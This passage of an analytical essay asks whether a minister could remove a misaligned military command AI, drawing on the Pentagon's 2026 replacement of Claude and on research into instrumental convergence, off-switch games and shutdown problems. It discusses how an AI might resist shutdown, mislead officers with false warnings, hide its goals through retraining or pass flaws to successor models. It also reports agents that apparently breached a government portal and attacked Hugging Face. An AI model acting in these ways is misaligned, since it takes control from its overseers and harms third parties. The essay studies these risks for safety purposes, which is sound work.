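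However, the forces fighting Iran never had to manage without AI. The order let them keep using Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon brought in replacements, and by Michael's account some users ended up with tools they preferred. In the minister's terms, the switching cost (C) included new workflows and security reviews, but the loss from being weaker in the meantime (G) was probably small. A phased handover is a sensible way to keep G down, and the minister could use one too, but she would need trained officers to take over from the AI, and she couldn't buy them from a supplier as the Pentagon could buy software.

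The Pentagon took 220 days to replace Claude, while Truman replaced MacArthur with Ridgway in one day. Ridgway could use the same staff, maps and radios as MacArthur, and nobody had to recertify him. But he had been an officer for 34 years, and the Army could not have produced another general with his experience in 220 days. The Pentagon already had agreements with three other AI companies when the dispute began. The advantage of software is that a government can buy an existing replacement, even if installing it takes months.

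Claude wasn't in command. In March, Kahn described the Pentagon's version as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It could summarize information but had no connection to weapons. According to the BBC's sources, officers used it and other models to identify possible targets and to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. There is no public evidence of how often officers rejected those targets, so some headquarters may have come close to delegating the decision in practice. An AI that moved brigades would have been much harder to replace during a war, because an error in the first week could have lost a battle rather than just made a brief inaccurate.

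The reason for the removal also limits what the case can show. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract dispute that both sides knew about from the start, so no investigator had to discover a hidden fault in Claude. The decision was also easier because officials could blame the supplier instead of admitting that they had chosen a bad AI. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. If the government had been worried about misalignment, replacing Claude with another such model would not obviously have helped.

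The minister would also be asking her army to use AI for fewer things, whereas the American government wanted AI to do more. It removed Claude because Anthropic would not allow every lawful use, and it wanted suppliers that would. In January, Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Everyone who wanted AI to do more would resist the minister, and in the American case those people included the officials who gave the order.

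### The model and its job

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from a job and gave the job to other models. This replaced the software without abolishing the job.

The lead among AI models changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks.

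Removing Claude took 220 days, more than four times the median time a model held first place on the index. This suggests that a military can't switch to every new leader, and it doesn't have to, because a model in second place still works. The index measures general ability, not how well a model runs a headquarters. Still, the median shows that the fate of any one model reveals little about whether militaries will keep giving the work to AI. A typical leader lost first place within seven weeks of its release, while militaries went on using AI for more of their work.

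Suppose that the minister's army replaced its command AI twice a year for ten years. Twenty models would have held command, and the government could truthfully say that it had removed nineteen of them. Yet human officers might not have directed the brigades for a single day in that time. The swaps would prove that the ministry controlled its suppliers, but not whether people could still do the work. They would even make AI command more secure, because if officers cited a particular model's faults as a reason to take command back, the ministry would just install another model.

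Frequent swaps give the army more chances to get rid of a bad model and keep any single company from becoming indispensable. They also make it harder for officers to notice when something is wrong, because people learn a model's typical mistakes by working with it. Kahn worried that the risk of automation bias would rise slightly just after the change, while users still checked for Claude's errors and the new model made different ones. An army that replaced its AI every few months would face this risk each time.

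The Pentagon concluded from the dispute that it needed more models. Michael said that relying on only one had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic, because another company's model might be better within weeks. During 2026 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and by September its general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, offered both ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon also gave Maven permanent funding a month after ordering Claude's removal. With several suppliers, it can remove any one model more easily, but doing so no longer interrupts its use of AI.

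AI's role in the department seems to have grown while Claude was being removed, though the evidence is uneven. One official told Vincent that his staff could not bring him work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil didn't let him build agents or use AI in his inbox. He paid for Claude at home and said it let him finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Both officials wanted AI in their everyday work, and neither asked for people to take that work back.

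The staff who returned to Excel in March came closest to what the minister wants. For a time, they did work that Claude had been doing for them, which suggests that they still had the skill after a year or two of using it. But they were searching data, not directing a battle, and an official called the whole change wasteful. Reuters didn't report how many people went back to manual work, how much slower they were, or whether they stopped as soon as another model arrived. The minister would need to know this to judge how long her own officers would take.

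## Whether a misaligned AI could be retrained or would resist removal

When the Pentagon removed Claude, some users delayed and Anthropic sued, but the model played no part in the dispute. In the arguments so far, the AI has also been passive. It can become entrenched without resisting removal, because an army can come to depend on it even if it does nothing to encourage this. But a misaligned AI that understood its own position might act to stay in command. Skeptics can reply that the minister may not need to remove the AI, because engineers could retrain it.

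### Why staying in command helps with most goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, and it would play less chess if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist both, even without a survival instinct.

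The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He expects intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same things, such as survival, unchanged goals and resources, because these are useful for almost any purpose. The command AI that pursues a high ratio of enemy losses to its own side's is an example, because it can't improve the ratio once officers have taken back its brigades.

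In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the inference is much weaker than Bostrom claims. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow therefore imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices it would be likely to make.

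He finds no general bias toward self-preservation. He does find a bias toward choices that allow more choices later, but this can conflict with self-preservation. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

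Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. In his example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. It keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will keep them two times out of three. Gallow notes that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. If he is right, an AI with random desires would be more likely to resist retraining than retirement.

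But a command AI's goals wouldn't be random. Gallow assumes random goals only for the sake of argument, and he considers it a fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task. Training an AI on simulated campaigns will probably give it goals related to campaigns, which it can pursue only while it commands forces. His objection therefore weakens the general thesis more than it weakens the worry about a command AI. Training could also teach the AI to accept orders to stand down. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that whether continued operation becomes useful to an AI depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI won't necessarily resist intervention.

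*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the claim about goals, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue one it still has. This may be correct as an account of rationality. But the minister needs to know what the AI will do while it still has its old goal and can predict what would happen if engineers changed it.

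### When an AI would accept being switched off

An AI can also have a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

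Suppose the minister's AI is deciding whether to move a brigade. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the move is worth +10 to the country and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If the AI moves the brigade immediately, the expected value is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for an officer who always judges correctly, she will allow a good move and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). An AI whose goal is to benefit the country will wait, because it can learn from her decision whether the move is good.

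Now suppose the officer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She sometimes blocks a good move and sometimes allows a bad one, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is better than acting only while *e*, the chance that she is wrong, is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if she is wrong one time in ten, but only 1 if she is wrong half the time, and in that case the AI would do better for the country by ignoring her.

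The limit of 0.4 is also the AI's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a well-meaning AI should defer to the officer only if she makes fewer mistakes than it would. If it is 95 percent sure of the move, it should defer only if she is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

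Years of war would probably make an AI less willing to defer to officers. It would become more confident as it gathered data, while officers who rarely directed brigades would make more mistakes, especially if they had only seconds to decide. The AI could stop deferring even though its goals hadn't changed.

Developers could make the AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful. The loss is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from. A command AI has a great many, and a general staff in the middle of a war would be reluctant to give up any of its performance.

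Later papers generalize the result and question its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning about an AI that knows a person is irrational and is too certain of what she wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences, or might value it but fail to learn the real ones.

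Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. An AI that runs a headquarters would have many such sources, because it reads reports from the whole army.

### Why a misaligned AI would not defer

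The off-switch game assumes that the AI is trying to serve the human. Suppose instead that the AI pursuing the loss ratio receives a ceasefire offer. By its own measure, rejecting the offer and fighting on is worth 10, but first asking an officer who would overrule it nine times out of ten is worth only 1. A better officer gives the AI more reason to wait in the original game, but less reason here. Her veto gives the AI no information about how to improve the ratio.

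A small programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that learns what a human values but has a 10 percent chance of starting with a plus sign in its formula where there should be a minus. In half of the cases with this error, an action that loses her 50 looks to the AI like a gain of 54. The AI takes the action even if she tells it to shut down, because it doesn't allow for the formula being wrong. This happens 5 percent of the time, so her average loss is 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the AI.

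If engineers program the AI to obey every shutdown order regardless of its own calculations, the human can expect a gain of 0.9. But the loss returns if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this reliably. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that only makes up for what the AI would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. They show that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

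These results concern idealized agents, so they can't show how likely a real command AI is to resist. They suggest the minister shouldn't rely on its good intentions. Carey recommends looking for designs that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part works, even if the rest of the system is wrong. Drones that reject orders that lack an officer's current code would follow this principle.

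A command AI could also resist removal without tampering with its off switch, because its ordinary work influences the people who would remove it. If it told the general staff that the neighbor was massing troops, the minister might postpone her proposal. Officers with no separate sources might not be able to tell whether the warning was false. To do this deliberately, the AI would have to understand that its removal was under discussion and plan to avoid it. An AI that pursued the ratio within each battle but had no concept of its own role wouldn't do so. Deliberate resistance is therefore less certain than dependence.

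### What retraining changes

Retraining adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs score better on new examples. If inspectors found that the minister's AI had been describing honest ceasefire offers as tricks, engineers could show it a thousand simulated offers and penalize it whenever it rejected an honest one. It would soon accept nearly all the honest offers.

Retraining would have changed how the AI behaves in situations like the engineers' examples. But because the engineers would have scored only its answers, an AI that had come to value peace would get the same score as one that had merely learned to accept peace offers like the simulated ones. In some tests, unwanted behavior has survived retraining meant to remove it.

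Retraining also leaves the AI in command throughout, so it doesn't revoke the AI's authority. The general staff would probably prefer this, because nobody would have to learn a new job and the army would be no weaker in the meantime. But the minister would have to decide whether the retrained AI was safe, and her most obvious evidence would be how well it had fought.

### What a good war record can show

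A misaligned AI may have good reason to obey orders. Suppose it values what it would gain by disobeying an order at 10 and its command at 100, and it would lose its command if anyone noticed the disobedience. It will obey whenever the chance of detection is above 10 percent. The AI that pursues the loss ratio doesn't need to make this calculation until the enemy offers terms, because it has no reason to disobey before then.

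Suppose the government starts with a 5 percent estimate that the AI is misaligned. If an aligned AI and a misaligned one are equally likely to fight well for five years, five good years shouldn't change that estimate. But if a misaligned AI had a 1 percent chance each month of making a revealing mistake, it would have only about a 55 percent chance of getting through all 60 months without one. A clean record would then lower the estimate to about 2.8 percent. That is below the earlier dividing line of 3.5 percent, so the leaders would keep the AI, which would be the right decision given those numbers.

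The record can't show whether the 1 percent figure is correct, though. That depends on how often the war put the AI in situations where its goals and the country's would lead to different orders. If the enemy never offered terms, five years of fighting wouldn't have tested how the AI responds to an offer. Officers could stage offers in exercises, but an AI that recognized an exercise might respond differently than it would in war.

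### Anthropic's report on repairing known failures

Skeptics can point to more encouraging evidence from August 2026, when Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, had mitigated all ten failures chosen as targets. This suggests that AI could help fix failures in AI systems, perhaps faster than human engineers could alone.

Ten successes out of ten don't prove that the method always works. If it worked only 74 percent of the time, it would still succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. But even a 74 percent success rate would help the minister, because it would reduce a 5 percent chance of misalignment to 1.3 percent, well below the dividing line.

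However, this calculation assumes that the researchers know what to repair. Somebody had already identified the ten targeted failures, whereas nothing has gone visibly wrong in the minister's country. Mitigating a failure can mean making it rarer or less harmful without eliminating it. Anthropic was also reporting on its own work, with no enemy trying to exploit the remaining faults. If retraining only taught a command AI to conceal its goal, the true chance of misalignment would stay at 5 percent while the leaders believed it was 1.3 percent.

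### Whether a successor would inherit the flaw

If the minister doesn't trust retraining, she can order a new model. But the developers may well use the old one to help build it, and the old AI could then pass on its goals without copying itself. If it grades the new model's answers during training, the new model will learn to give answers that the old one rates highly. If those ratings favor a high loss ratio, so will the new model. This can happen without the old AI intending it, but if it did intend to preserve its goal, it could use the grading to do so.

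Carey also shows that an AI which accepts its own shutdown under one of the reward schemes won't necessarily build helpers that accept theirs. A minister who had tested the old AI's off switch would therefore also have to test the off switch of everything that AI had helped to make.

The army could pass the flaw on to a replacement even if the old AI took no part in building it. By the end of the war, the best records of how to run a modern headquarters would be the AI's orders, and developers would probably use them as examples of good command. The ministry would then compare the candidates in simulated campaigns and might choose the one with the best ratio. Human officers could pick up the same bias if the staff college taught them from those campaigns.

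A skeptic can fairly answer that the new model isn't a copy of the old one, and that the flaw has to survive every replacement to persist. If each successor had an 80 percent chance of inheriting it, the chance that it survived five replacements would be about 33 percent. At 95 percent, the chance would be about 77 percent, so the outcome depends heavily on how much the developers rely on the old model. The minister could lower the risk by buying from a company that had no access to the old AI, keeping that AI's orders out of the training data, and having people grade a sample of the answers. She could also judge the candidates on whether they recognized an honest ceasefire offer, and not just on their results in battle.

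### How OpenAI stopped its own systems in 2026

OpenAI's actions in 2026 show that a leading developer could still stop its systems. On August 18, it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After an incident on September 20, it stopped the affected training run. By September 25, it had said it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests.

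These responses support the skeptics on two of the three steps of revocation. OpenAI decided within days or weeks to stop valuable work, and it was able to do so. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, it also noticed the problem before release. But the company was stopping its own systems, and no army needed them to defend a city at the time, so the minister's decision would be harder to make and much harder to carry out.

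OpenAI was slower to notice some of what its systems had done. One of its agents gained access to an Australian government portal on June 18, but the company didn't learn of it until August, between 44 and 74 days later. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Unlike the delay with nuclear predelegation, which came mostly in deciding to act, the delay with the Australian portal came in noticing a reason to act. The skeptics' arguments are weakest on this kind of delay.

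A 44-day delay would be serious in a headquarters, since the 1991 Gulf War lasted only about six weeks. An AI's errors in command might also take longer to discover than access to a portal, because that access can leave a record on somebody else's computer. If the minister's AI described an honest ceasefire offer as a trick, the people best placed to contradict it would be the enemy officials who made the offer, and her government would have little reason to believe them.
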